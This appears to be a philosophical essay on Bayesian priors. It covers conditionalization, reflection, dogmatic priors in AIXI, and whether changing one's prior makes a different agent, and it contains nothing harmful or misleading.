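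The result extends to learning. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) shows that conditionalization maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to have given credences in a given state of the world. Before the evidence arrives, the reasoner chooses what to believe after each possible result. Suppose the coin-watcher considers a plan to adopt a credence of 8/9 in the two-headed coin after three heads, as if its prior had been 0.5, instead of the 8/17 that conditionalization gives. Three heads have a probability of 0.2125, so the plan raises its expected squared error by 0.2125 × (8/9 − 8/17)², or about 0.037. Under suitable conditions, including a strictly proper measure, every plan that departs from conditionalization for some possible result has lower expected epistemic utility.

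But a reasoner uses the prior in question to calculate the expected accuracy of keeping or changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* describes conditionalizing as best "by the lights of the agent's original credence function". Suppose a reasoner has a prior of 0.1 that a coin is two-headed. It expects a squared error of 0.09 if it keeps that prior and 0.25 if it switches to 0.5. A reasoner with a prior of 0.5 expects an error of 0.25 if it keeps its prior and 0.41 if it switches to 0.1. Each expects switching to raise its error by 0.16. If half of all such coins are two-headed, reasoners with the prior of 0.1 will have an average error of 0.41 instead of the 0.09 they expect, and they can't discover this by calculating expected accuracy.

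The same calculation underlies the claim that agents cannot recognize priors better than their own. A reasoner can, however, expect to become more accurate without knowing in which direction it will move. In the earlier example, the dealer's answer will move the coin-watcher from 0.1 to either 0.5 or 0.05. The coin-watcher's expected error is 0.09 if it ignores the dealer and 0.07 if it listens. This is allowed because the planned revision is an update of a larger prior. The accuracy argument is a good reason not to make any other kind of planned revision, but only for a reasoner that still trusts its prior.

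### The value of free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a reasoner should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. He assumed that looking doesn't change the options or their outcomes, and that the reasoner is certain it will conditionalize and then maximize expected utility. After seeing a result, the reasoner will pick the option with the highest expected utility given that result, which is at least as good as the option it would have picked without looking. Looking is therefore at least as good on average, weighting each result by its probability. It is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another option better than the one the reasoner would have picked without looking.

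The coin-watcher's earlier bet, for example, pays 3 if the coin is two-headed and loses 2 if it is fair. Without seeing any tosses, the coin-watcher would refuse the bet and get 0. With three free tosses, it expects 0.075 from its best policy, so the tosses are worth that much to it.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents an argument by Brown that uses the same steps to compare updating rules. If a reasoner could choose now which rule will govern its later credences, and so its later choices, it would always expect conditionalization to do at least as well as any alternative. In some decisions, it would expect every alternative to do worse.

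A planned change of prior can make free evidence look harmful. Suppose the coin-watcher will receive the offer after a single toss and knows that, if it sees a head, it will reason as if its prior had been 0.5. Its credence that the coin is two-headed will then be 2/3, and it will accept the bet. By its present prior, accepting is a mistake, because it would win 3 with probability 0.1 and lose 2 with probability 0.45, an expected loss of 0.6. So it should be willing to pay up to 0.6 to have someone cover the coin. A reasoner that conditionalizes would refuse the bet after one head and would have no reason to avoid looking.

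This is a problem for anyone who expects to change their prior, because they disagree now with choices they will make later. Still, the figure of −0.6 is calculated from the earlier prior. With a prior of 0.5, the same plan wins 3 with probability 0.5 and loses 2 with probability 0.25, for an expected gain of 1. Good's theorem doesn't determine which prior the reasoner should use to evaluate the plan, and the objection to the accuracy argument applies here too.

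### Trusting later credences

Good's reasoner trusts its future self. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed such trust as a general requirement, the reflection principle. If a person supposes that tomorrow their credence in A will be r, their credence in A on that supposition should already be r:

P(A | tomorrow's credence in A is r) = r.

Averaging over the possible values of r gives the version described earlier, on which a person's present credence is the average of the credences they might have later. The coin-watcher that expects to move from 0.1 to 0.5 whatever happens violates the principle, which requires it to be at 0.5 already.

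One argument for reflection begins with the assumption that your future credences will come from conditionalizing on true evidence. If you learn that you will have a credence of r, you therefore also learn that your evidence will support r, even if you don't yet know what that evidence is. Another argument is the diachronic Dutch book, since violating reflection leaves you open to the same kind of sure loss.

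There are, however, convincing counterexamples to reflection. Suppose someone knows they have just swallowed a drug that will, within the hour, make them 99% confident that they can fly. Reflection would require them to be 99% confident now that they will be able to fly in an hour, but the sensible response is to take precautions, such as asking a friend to lock the windows. Forgetting is a more ordinary case. A person who had porridge this morning is certain of it, but in a year they will remember nothing about the day and will have a credence of 0.2, because they have porridge about one day in five. Reflection would require them to give up their certainty today. A bookmaker who sold them a ticket that pays 1 if they had porridge this morning could charge 1 for it now and buy it back for 0.2 next year. They would lose 0.8 without having done anything that most people would call irrational.

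*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether philosophers should distrust all arguments of this kind, including Lewis's for conditionalization, if one of them supports reflection, a principle with clear counterexamples. Rachael Briggs has proposed a "suppositional test" meant to preserve the argument for conditionalization while discarding the one for reflection. The paper rejects the test on the grounds that it sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

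As Huttegger notes, philosophers often restrict reflection to situations in which a person gains information, which excludes the cases of the drug and the forgotten breakfast. But the restricted principle doesn't count against a change of prior that isn't a response to information. A critic of such a change would first have to show that only new information can justify changing one's credences, an assumption Hacking said no one had argued for.

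### Norms for a process

Some philosophers conclude that rationality concerns only a person's state of mind at a single time. Schwarz discusses a challenge that encourages this view. Suppose you know your own previous credences and those of two other people whose judgment you respect as much as your own. Why should you update your previous credences rather than theirs, or a mixture of all three?

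Schwarz replies that the challenge rests on a misunderstanding of conditionalization, which is a norm for how a state of mind should develop. The old credences matter because the development starts from them. The norm doesn't require a person to look them up later and adopt a revised version, and the person need not even have access to them by then. He asks the reader to imagine a creature made of one-second segments of different rational people, joined in random order. Each segment is coherent, but no one would regard the whole as a rational agent, or as an agent at all. Someone who watches another person put two apples into an empty box and take one out should believe that one apple is left, and Schwarz thinks this only makes sense if later beliefs should preserve earlier information.

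This is a good argument that an agent's beliefs need some continuity, but a much weaker one for never changing a prior. A person who revises their prior once in ten years, after long thought, and otherwise conditionalizes is very different from the stitched creature.

Schwarz mainly argues against the view that credences should always match what one's present evidence supports. This is the ur-prior rule described earlier, with the ur-prior given by how strongly evidence really supports each claim. The rule requires a fixed prior in one sense, but Schwarz shows that it can conflict with carrying one's beliefs forward. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On some common assumptions about evidence, your evidence no longer favours either answer to the question of which one you are, so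 the ur-prior rule requires you to be undecided. Schwarz says you should stay confident that you are an ordinary person, because you were confident of it on Monday, before you finished the brain, and have since learnt nothing that you would then have counted as evidence against it.

He supports this with the same arguments that others use for conditionalization. In a variant where you duplicate your whole body, becoming undecided would make your beliefs foreseeably less accurate and leave you open to a simple Dutch book. On Monday you would pay $0.90 for a bet that pays $1 if you once went to school, and on Saturday, no longer sure that you have a past, you would sell it for $0.60. You could also manipulate your own beliefs. If you found a lump in your neck, you could have someone make 100 copies of you with harmless lumps, and then become confident that yours was harmless. So a defender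 of fixed priors has to decide what should stay fixed. A reasoner that conditions a fixed ur-prior on its present evidence can end up with different credences from one that carries its earlier credences forward, even though neither has changed its standards.

Schwarz's principle is that a person shouldn't revise a belief in response to information that they rationally regarded as irrelevant to it beforehand. He grants that the principle may need exceptions for people who have reason to doubt their own rationality, who acquire new concepts, who change their epistemic perspective, or who can improve their beliefs without relevant evidence. These are some of the cases in which a person might reasonably change a prior, so his defence of dynamic norms leaves room for such changes. He also states his norms for ideal agents, who never forget and already know the answer to every solvable mathematical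 problem. He thinks it can be rational for people with limited memories to forget.

### Following a commitment and replacing it

Levi's distinction between full beliefs and confirmational commitments helps separate what the arguments support from what they leave open. A person who learns E should conditionalize on E as long as a commitment built by conditionalization stays in force. To conclude that people should always conditionalize, one must add the requirement that the commitment never change. Levi calls this confirmational tenacity and rejects it. He thinks people must follow a commitment while they hold it but can be justified in replacing it.

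In the Dutch book, the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.6 given E but plans to have a credence of 0.4 in A after learning E. This plan conflicts with a commitment the reasoner still holds. It has no reason to abandon the 0.6, since any reason it already had would presumably have affected its current credences. A reasoner that later discovers a fault in its commitment and then replaces it never has this conflict. Most of the premises in the arguments above concern plans, which a reasoner makes under its current commitment.

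Levi thinks people need a justification for changing their commitments. Someone who replaces a prior of 0.1 with 0.5 on a whim obeys the rules of probability before and after, but has no justification for the change. Levi therefore wants a person in doubt to move first to a position that favours neither prior. He disagrees with defenders of a permanently fixed prior about what needs defending. He thinks a person needs no further argument for keeping a commitment unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that they can't dismiss such a reason merely because the commitment came first.

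### What a bad prior can cost

Keeping a prior often does little harm, because evidence can outweigh it. After ten heads in a row, a reasoner that started with a credence of 0.1 that the coin is two-headed rather than fair reaches 0.991, and one that started at 0.5 reaches 0.999. But these reasoners have no influence on the tosses, whereas an agent that acts on the world partly determines what it will observe. A bad prior can stop such an agent from making the observations that would outweigh that prior.

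*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI. The proof starts with any computable policy, however poor, and an ordinary universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment. It then adds a trap, an environment that produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities the ordinary prior assigns while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The "dogmatic prior" mixes the two, giving most of the weight to the trap and the rest to the ordinary prior.

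Suppose the weights are in the ratio of 10 to 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture give every observation the same probability, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1. At every step, the agent calculates that departing from the policy would bring no reward with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11, for an expected value of no more than 0.091. If the agent expects more than 0.1 from following the policy, it keeps following it.

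A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a very bad policy. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, the agent can get only one digit in three right, when guessing at random would get half. In a task of repeatedly choosing among slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something on average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't include the mixture itself. The adapted proof gives each environment a twin that behaves identically under the policy but punishes any departure from it, and shifts most of the prior weight to the twins.

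The arguments for conditionalization don't show that this agent is doing anything wrong. It conditionalizes, so it has no planned deviation for Lewis's bookmaker to exploit, and it expects its own credences to be more accurate than any others. It would also accept free evidence, as it should by Good's theorem. But the evidence it needs isn't free, because its prior implies that it would probably lose all future reward by collecting that evidence.

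Leike and Hutter also show that an agent's measured intelligence depends heavily on the prior used in the measure. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same prior as the agent, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if it has a dogmatic prior and the measure uses a different one.

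These results don't mean that Bayesian agents usually get stuck. Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural, and AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows. In some settings, a Bayesian agent comes to act optimally under any prior that gives the true environment some weight. In one such setting, no action can permanently cut the agent off from any part of its environment, and the agent looks further ahead as time passes. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes the general point that an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never learn that it was wrong, and considers this danger greater for updateless agents, though its author expects reasonable priors to reach agreement in practice. But an agent can't use its own prior to tell whether that prior is reasonable.

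An agent can escape the effects of a bad prior without changing it by exploring more than the prior recommends. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that keeps its prior but adds periods of deliberate exploration, so it does not always maximize expected utility under that prior. Whichever universal prior it starts with, its average performance approaches the best possible from the situations it reaches. However, it can meet this standard by falling into a trap where every policy is equally bad. It must also take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

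## Whether a new prior makes a new agent

An agent with a dogmatic prior would often do far better with a different prior. But according to one argument, no agent can change its prior, because the result would be a different agent.

1. Decision theory tells agents apart by their preferences over policies.
2. An agent's prior helps to fix those preferences.
3. So a new prior gives new preferences.
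4. So an agent with a new prior is a different agent.

Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* attributes what it calls the orthodox view of decision theory to Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. On this view, preferences over acts with uncertain outcomes are fundamental. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some probability function and utility function together represent them, meaning that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The prior and the utilities then only summarize the preferences, so the theory can identify the agent only by those preferences.

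The argument concerns policies because an agent's preferences over single acts change whenever it learns something. The coin-watcher refuses the bet before any toss and accepts it after three heads, but no one would say it had become a different agent. Under its prior, the policy "take the bet after three heads, refuse it otherwise" ranked highest from the start.

Changing the prior from 0.1 to 0.5 affects how the coin-watcher ranks policies. If the offer comes after a single toss that lands heads, the coin-watcher refuses the bet with a prior of 0.1 and accepts it with a prior of 0.5. But if the offer comes only after the third toss, the best policy is the same for every prior above 1/13. A theory that distinguishes agents by how they would rank every possible policy is very strict, because even a change from 0.1 to 0.1001 would reverse the ranking for some bet and so produce a new agent.

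### A prior that cannot be wrong

Vladimir Nesov has defended a strong version of the argument. In *Bayesian Utility* (2009), he calls a prior an integral part of preference and describes calculations with probabilities as manipulations of "half of preference". He treats the prior as a fixed element of an ideal decision procedure. Beliefs change according to the prior, but the prior itself can't change according to the agent's former standards. He calls a change in these underlying standards value drift. He grants that humans can't prevent it, but thinks it is always undesirable by the person's earlier standards.

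Nesov also holds that a prior is neither correct nor incorrect, and compares it to the mass of the electron. A physicist's estimates of the mass can be more or less accurate, but the mass itself can't be, because it is what the estimates are about. Similarly, a person can approximate their own prior well or badly, but the prior itself has nothing further to match. He therefore argues that an agent with a "less accurate" prior can't recognize a "more accurate" one as better, since it has only its own prior to judge with.

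One objection is that a sighted person sees better than a blind person, even though the blind person can't recognize a sighted person by sight. Nesov answers that people have only their own eyes to use. Beliefs should be judged by how well they use the available information. If one person predicts heads on a fair coin, another predicts tails, and the coin lands tails, the second person was lucky and didn't understand the evidence any better.

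This is a good defence of the reasoner, but it doesn't show that priors can't be inaccurate. If half of all such coins are two-headed, someone who has counted them can say that a prior of 0.5 is closer to the truth than 0.1, even though a reasoner that starts at 0.1 may have done nothing irrational.

People can also discover faults in their own priors without outside help. Suppose a forecaster notices that she gives a probability of 0.03 to a flood next year, but 0.05 to a flood next year caused by an earthquake. This is incoherent, because every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood. If she changes both numbers to 0.04, her total squared error will be smaller whatever happens.

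| What happens | Error with 0.03 and 0.05 | Error with 0.04 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood caused by an earthquake | 1.8434 | 1.8432 |
| Flood with another cause | 0.9434 | 0.9232 |
| No flood | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |

She can see this without any new evidence about floods. She therefore recognizes another set of probabilities as better than her own, which Nesov's argument seems to rule out.

A defender of Nesov can reply that incoherent numbers aren't really a prior, and that a coherent reasoner would find no such improvement. The second claim is right if the measure of accuracy is strictly proper. In *Preferring the less reliable method*, Schwarz denies the more general claim that every method of forming beliefs automatically looks more accurate than its rivals to the people who use it. He credits the puzzle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that the aim of having true beliefs can't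 by itself explain why a person's credences should look best when judged by those same credences.

The forecaster might distinguish the ideal prior she is trying to follow from the prior that describes how she actually responds to evidence. She uses the actual one but believes the ideal one is better. Nesov argues that in such cases the ideal prior is the agent's real prior, and the other is a tool the agent uses in the meantime and may replace. He also argues that if an agent revises its priors by a rule, the rule belongs to a fixed prior, and the agent is only revising beliefs that someone has chosen to call priors.

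This makes "prior" ambiguous, which weakens the argument about identity. If a person's prior is the ideal they would follow if they could, it may never change, and most of what people call changing a prior, including the forecaster's correction, doesn't change it and so leaves the agent the same. If a person's prior is whatever describes their actual responses to evidence, it often changes, and the person can have good reasons for the change. The argument requires a prior that both changes and sets all the person's standards. Few people have an ideal prior definite enough to settle whether a given revision followed it, and saying afterwards that they must have had one repeats the mistake of inventing a larger prior to fit any change of mind.

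### Trading probability against utility

The step from a new prior to new preferences also has a gap, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility. Suppose there are two states, each with a probability of 0.5, and a policy yields utility u₁ in one and u₂ in the other. Its expected utility is

0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂.

Now change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, divide every utility in the first state by 1.6, and divide every utility in the second by 0.4. The expected utility becomes

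0.8 × (u₁ / 1.6) + 0.2 × (u₂ / 0.4) = 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂.

Each policy's result is unchanged, so the agent ranks the policies as it did before. Utilities that vary with the state in this way are called state-dependent, and they are common. An umbrella, for example, is worth more to its owner when it rains.

The coin-watcher can change its prior from 0.1 to 0.5 in the same way. The change multiplies the probability of the two-headed coin by 5 and that of the fair coin by 5/9. To compensate, the coin-watcher must divide its utilities by 5 if the coin is two-headed and multiply them by 9/5 if it is fair. The bet that paid 3 or lost 2 now pays 0.6 or loses 3.6.

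| | Prior 0.1, original utilities | Prior 0.5, adjusted utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the two-headed coin at the start | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of the bet at the start | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability after three heads | 8/17 (0.47) | 8/9 (0.89) |
| Expected utility of the bet after three heads | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The expected utilities after three heads differ only because the two versions divide the same number, 0.075, by different probabilities of seeing three heads. Within each version, the divisor is the same for every option, so both versions make the same choices after any evidence.

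They would give the same answers even if someone fined them for inaccuracy. Suppose a researcher asks the coin-watcher, before any toss, for its probability that the coin is two-headed, and fines it in proportion to its squared error. With its original prior and utilities, it does best by answering 0.1. With the new prior and adjusted utilities, a fine matters nine times as much if the coin is fair as if it is two-headed, so the coin-watcher lowers its answer from 0.5 to 0.1. Its choices, including its reports, would not reveal that its prior had changed.

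A change of prior therefore alters an agent's preferences over policies only if its utilities don't change to compensate, and they usually don't. For example, a physicist who starts taking a new theory more seriously doesn't also start to care less about what happens if the theory is true. Some changes can't be offset. If an agent cares which policy it follows in some state and then lowers that state's probability to zero, no finite utility can restore the state's influence on its choices.

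Savage's theory rules out offsetting a change in probabilities with a change in utilities, because it assumes that an outcome is equally good in every state. Under that assumption, the agent's preferences determine a single probability function, so changing the function always changes some preference. But the agent's choices do not establish that the assumption is true. A person who is indifferent between a bet on rain and an equal bet against it may think the two equally likely, or may think rain unlikely but value money more when it rains.

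### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

Savage separates states, which the agent doesn't control, from acts, which assign an outcome to each state. He requires the agent to rank all such assignments, even the absurd ones. In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework in which the agent ranks propositions instead. The agent gives a probability and a desirability to each proposition, such as "The coin is two-headed" or "I take the bet". Since the agent has beliefs about its own acts, the framework appeals to people who want to treat agents as parts of the world.

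The desirability of a proposition, V, is an average over the ways it could be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Let Q(A) = P(A)V(A), which Nesov calls "shouldness". When A and B are mutually exclusive, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) and Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B). In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Demski presents a geometric picture of this, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow on a graph, with P measured across and Q upward. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes.

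Redrawing the axes can change every arrow without changing which are steeper. The general transformation is

P′ = aP + bQ and Q′ = cP + dQ.

The new desirability is V′ = (c + dV) / (a + bV). This increases with V as long as ad − bc is positive and every possible proposition keeps a positive probability, so the agent's preferences stay the same. If b is zero, the transformation only changes the scale of desirability, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If b isn't zero, it also changes the relative probabilities of some propositions. Nesov's version sets a = α, b = 1 − β, c = 1 − α and d = β, so α + β must be greater than 1. (*Bayesian Utility* prints the condition as α > β, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

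Demski gives the example of a traveller who must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. In L-world, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandit-filled badlands (worth −1). In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (worth 0.5) and the left path to a swamp (worth −0.5). The traveller also gives each path a probability of 0.5. Demski rotates the arrows by 30 degrees, but the effect is easier to calculate with P′ = P − 0.5Q and Q′ = Q.

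| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left path in R-world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path in L-world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right path in R-world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

The traveller goes left under both descriptions. Under the original one, the choice of path is not evidence about which world they are in. Under the new one it is, because the probability of L-world is 2/7 if they go left and 2/3 if they go right. Demski found a correlation of this kind surprising but accepts it as a consequence of the framework. The correlation could instead be a reason to doubt that P′ describes anyone's beliefs, since nothing in the story connects the traveller's choice with the geography.

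The framework allows much less compensation than the earlier calculation with policies did. The formula for P′ multiplies the probability of a proposition by a + bV, which depends only on how desirable the proposition is. The transformation therefore can't change the odds between two equally desirable propositions. If the coin-watcher doesn't mind which kind of coin it has, no such transformation can take it from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds. Changing its odds in this way must alter some of its preferences, however its utilities are adjusted. If there is no limit to how good or how bad a proposition can be, b must be zero, because any other value would make some probability negative, and so the relative probabilities of propositions can't change at all.

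The framework is stricter because it covers preferences that no choice of policy can express. With its original utilities, the coin-watcher prefers "the coin is two-headed and I gain 3" to "the coin is fair and I gain 2". The adjusted utilities of these are 0.6 and 3.6, so it now prefers the second. But it can't choose what kind of coin it has, so it never acts on this preference. A change of prior can therefore reverse a preference over propositions while leaving every preference over policies intact. Whether this gives the agent "new preferences" depends on whether preferences over propositions count.

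### Probability as a degree of caring

Some people conclude that a prior is a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four interpretations of the weights a prior gives to possible worlds.

| What is real | What a world's weight measures | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One world | Belief that this world is the real one | We know nothing about how one world came to be real |
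| All worlds | Belief that one is in this world | Before any observation, we have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| Some worlds more than others | How real this world is | The degrees of reality seem arbitrary |
| All worlds | How much the agent cares about this world | The degrees of caring seem arbitrary |

Dai's main worry is that any particular prior contains some information, even though a prior should represent complete ignorance. A universal prior, for example, contains information about which machine the programs run on. Dai leans toward the caring reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, while arbitrary beliefs seem like a mistake.

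The caring reading can account for learning. Suppose the coin-watcher cares about each of the nine possible worlds to the degree given by its prior. After it sees three heads, its choice matters only in the two worlds where someone in its position has seen three heads, and it still cares about those worlds in the ratio 9 to 8. It therefore chooses exactly as it would after conditionalization, even though it cares about each world as much as it did before.

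If this reading is right, the argument that a new prior makes a new agent is more persuasive. Changing your prior would be like no longer caring about your children, and you could reasonably resist it for the same reason. But the reading also seems to let people believe whatever they like. In the discussion of Dai's essay, a critic asks why anyone should care about simple and indifferent worlds when they could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The reply is that people don't care in that way. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds were real, you probably wouldn't spend your savings on lottery tickets and ignore the worlds where you lose.

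That answer explains why people don't adopt a wishful prior, but not what would be wrong with having one. On the caring reading, a person who cared only about the winning worlds would be right to buy the tickets. Most people would say such a person is mistaken about their chances, but that criticism doesn't apply if the caring reading is correct.

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Robin Hanson (2018) objects to the idea that probability and utility are interchangeable. He grants that one can rescale them together without changing any decision. One could therefore assume that everyone has the same prior and explain all their differences by utilities, or equally well assume that everyone's priors differ. The rescaling doesn't favour either assumption. Hanson adds that people mean different things by the two terms, since someone who calls an event unlikely isn't saying that its outcomes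 matter less to them.

Finance offers a clear example of the difference, which a commenter on Demski's essay raises. Traders price some contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine how likely an event is with how much money is worth if it happens. Suppose a boom and a bust are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much in a bust. The risk-neutral probability of a bust is then 2/3. A trader who uses this number to set a price would still put the chance of a bust at 1/2 if asked for a forecast.

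In discussing Bolker's theorem, Joyce (1999) also rejects reducing the laws of rational belief to something else. A theory of rational choice that also includes judgments about which events are more likely doesn't have to recover an agent's beliefs from preferences alone. The trader's judgment that boom and bust are equally likely then counts as a fact about the trader that a risk-neutral description leaves out.

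Hanson seems right that people can usually distinguish how likely they think something is from how much they care about it. This is a problem for the claim that we can tell agents apart by their preferences over policies. The coin-watcher that moves from 0.1 to 0.5 and adjusts its utilities has changed both its beliefs and its values, but the orthodox view would count it as the same agent. On the caring reading, the adjusted coin-watcher has merely redescribed what it cared about. So a change of prior doesn't by itself make a new agent on either reading.

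### Bets that isolate belief

One way to separate belief from value is to find a prize that is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries several such prizes. He wants probabilities to be more than matters of taste, since someone who gives a 50% probability to Bigfoot being in the next room seems wrong in some important way. He considers defining probabilities by a universal prior, but objects that such a prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and rules out uncomputable worlds without justification. He then tries defining them by bets, so that your probability of rain is 37% if you are indifferent between receiving a prize if it rains and receiving the same prize if a random number falls below 0.37.

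Money is a poor prize in bets meant to measure how probable someone thinks an event is. Someone offered one dollar if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years, or ten dollars if there is, may choose the one dollar even if they think hyperinflation quite likely, because ten dollars would then buy very little. Because of this trade-off between probability and state-dependent utility, their choice makes hyperinflation look less probable than they believe it is.

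Matolcsi next considers pleasant experiences, such as eating a piece of chocolate, and tests them on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, she can choose chocolate if the coin landed heads, or chocolate if a random number falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent. If eating the chocolate on two forgotten occasions is twice as good as eating it on one, p is 1/3. If a repeated and forgotten experience adds nothing, p must satisfy

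½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½,

because the left-hand side is her overall chance of eating the chocolate at least once. The solution is about 0.382. Her "probability" thus depends on how she values repeated experiences, although she has no doubts about the coin or the researchers' plan.

His best candidate for a prize is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. Hyperinflation doesn't make such a planet less valuable, so a bet on it comes close to isolating belief. But this prize fails for some questions. In a bet on whether you live in a simulation, it matters whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. A bet on how many alien civilizations exist has a similar problem, because one more happy planet might be worth less in a universe that already has many.

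Matolcsi uses probabilities for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain. For questions like the simulation hypothesis, he declines to give a probability and asks which bet or decision is at issue. So when someone revises their views about rain or coins, there is a good test of whether their beliefs or their values have changed. But when someone revises how much weight to give to being in a simulation, the value of every available prize may depend on whether they are in one, and there may be no fact about whether the revision changed a belief or a value.

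### Three ways to be the same agent

Even if a new prior gives an agent new preferences, it doesn't follow that the agent is now a different one. "The same agent" can mean an agent with the same preferences, the same continuing system, or the same bearer of commitments, and an agent can remain the same in one of these senses but not in another.

| Case | Same preferences over policies | Same continuing system | Same bearer of commitments |
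|---|---|---|---|
| The coin-watcher sees three heads and updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It changes its prior from 0.1 to 0.5 and keeps its utilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| It changes its prior and adjusts its utilities to compensate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer runs an exact copy on another machine | Yes | No | No |
| An heir with different tastes inherits a debt | No | No | Yes |

Agents with the same preferences are alike in the way that two copies of a book are, but this doesn't settle how many agents there are. If an engineer runs two copies of the coin-watcher on different machines, one can go bankrupt while the other grows rich. Even if the copies' preferences differ because each wants money for itself, we couldn't use that difference to tell them apart, since we would have to know which agent was which before we could describe what each preferred.

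A system continues when its later states develop from its earlier ones in the right way. A person who revises a prior after long thought still has the same body, most of the same memories and all the same evidence, and the revision came from their own thinking. A sudden and complete enough revision can break this continuity. If a surgeon replaced all of a patient's memories, beliefs and aims overnight, we might doubt that the patient had survived. But that doubt would come from how much had changed and how it had happened, and changing one number in a prior while keeping everything else raises no such doubt.

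Commitments also survive most changes of prior. Suppose the coin-watcher sells a ticket for 0.1 that pays 1 if the coin is two-headed, and then changes its prior to 0.5. It now thinks the sale was a bad deal, but it still owes the money if the coin turns out to be two-headed. If a change of prior created a new agent that wasn't bound by the old one's commitments, anyone could escape a debt by changing their mind about something. Work on updateless agents also assumes that an agent stays the same in this sense. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes agents that revise their priors when they become aware of new possibilities or think about how to set a prior. Asking whether such an agent should still keep to its earlier plans assumes that it is the same agent that made them.

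The argument is therefore sound only if "a different agent" means an agent with different preferences. Its conclusion then adds little to its third step, that a new prior gives new preferences. The argument doesn't show that the earlier agent has ceased to exist or that its promises have lapsed.

Preferences may still matter most to an agent that is deciding whether to allow a change. By its present prior, the coin-watcher expects to lose 0.6 if it changes its prior to 0.5 and then receives the offer after one toss. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and to that extent Nesov is right that value drift is undesirable. By the same calculation, it should accept the change if someone offered it more than 0.6 to do so. If it faced no decision that depended on the coin, it would have no reason to object. Its resistance depends on how much it expects to lose by its present standards,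 not on whether it would survive the change.

### Reasoners one moment at a time

The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended time-slice rationality, the view that rationality concerns only a person's state of mind at a single time. If they are right, what you should believe now never depends on whether you are the same person as someone who existed yesterday. Knowing what your earlier self believed may still be useful, but only in the way that knowing what another person believed would be.

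Hedden supports the view with cases in which identity is unclear. Suppose a machine scans a woman, destroys her body, and builds two exact copies of it in different rooms. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both copies, as one, or as neither. If the rule "update your earlier credences on your new evidence" applied only to someone who is the same person as before, each copy would have to settle this dispute before she knew how confident to be that it was raining. That is very implausible, because both copies seem to have the same reasons to believe what the original woman had good evidence for.

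For time-slice theorists, then, whether a new prior makes a new agent does not affect what anyone should believe. A person who woke up with a different prior would have the same obligations whether or not they were the person who went to bed. The idea that a person must stay true to themselves also does not support keeping a fixed prior, because on their view a disagreement between Monday's and Tuesday's selves is much like Christensen's disagreement between two people.

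Hedden thinks that only one prior is fully rational, and that everyone's credences at every moment should match that prior conditional on their evidence. On his view, it is always an improvement for anyone to switch to that prior and always a mistake to switch away from it.

The time-slice view is much more permissive if several priors are rational. Suppose that 0.1 and 0.5 are both reasonable starting probabilities that the coin is two-headed. A reasoner could then use 0.1 on Monday, 0.5 on Tuesday and 0.1 again on Wednesday, with no new evidence, and break no rule on any of those days. Yet it could hardly finish a project that depended on the coin, because each day it might undo the previous day's work. A time-slice theorist can say that this is unfortunate but not irrational, just as it would be if three colleagues worked on different days and couldn't agree.

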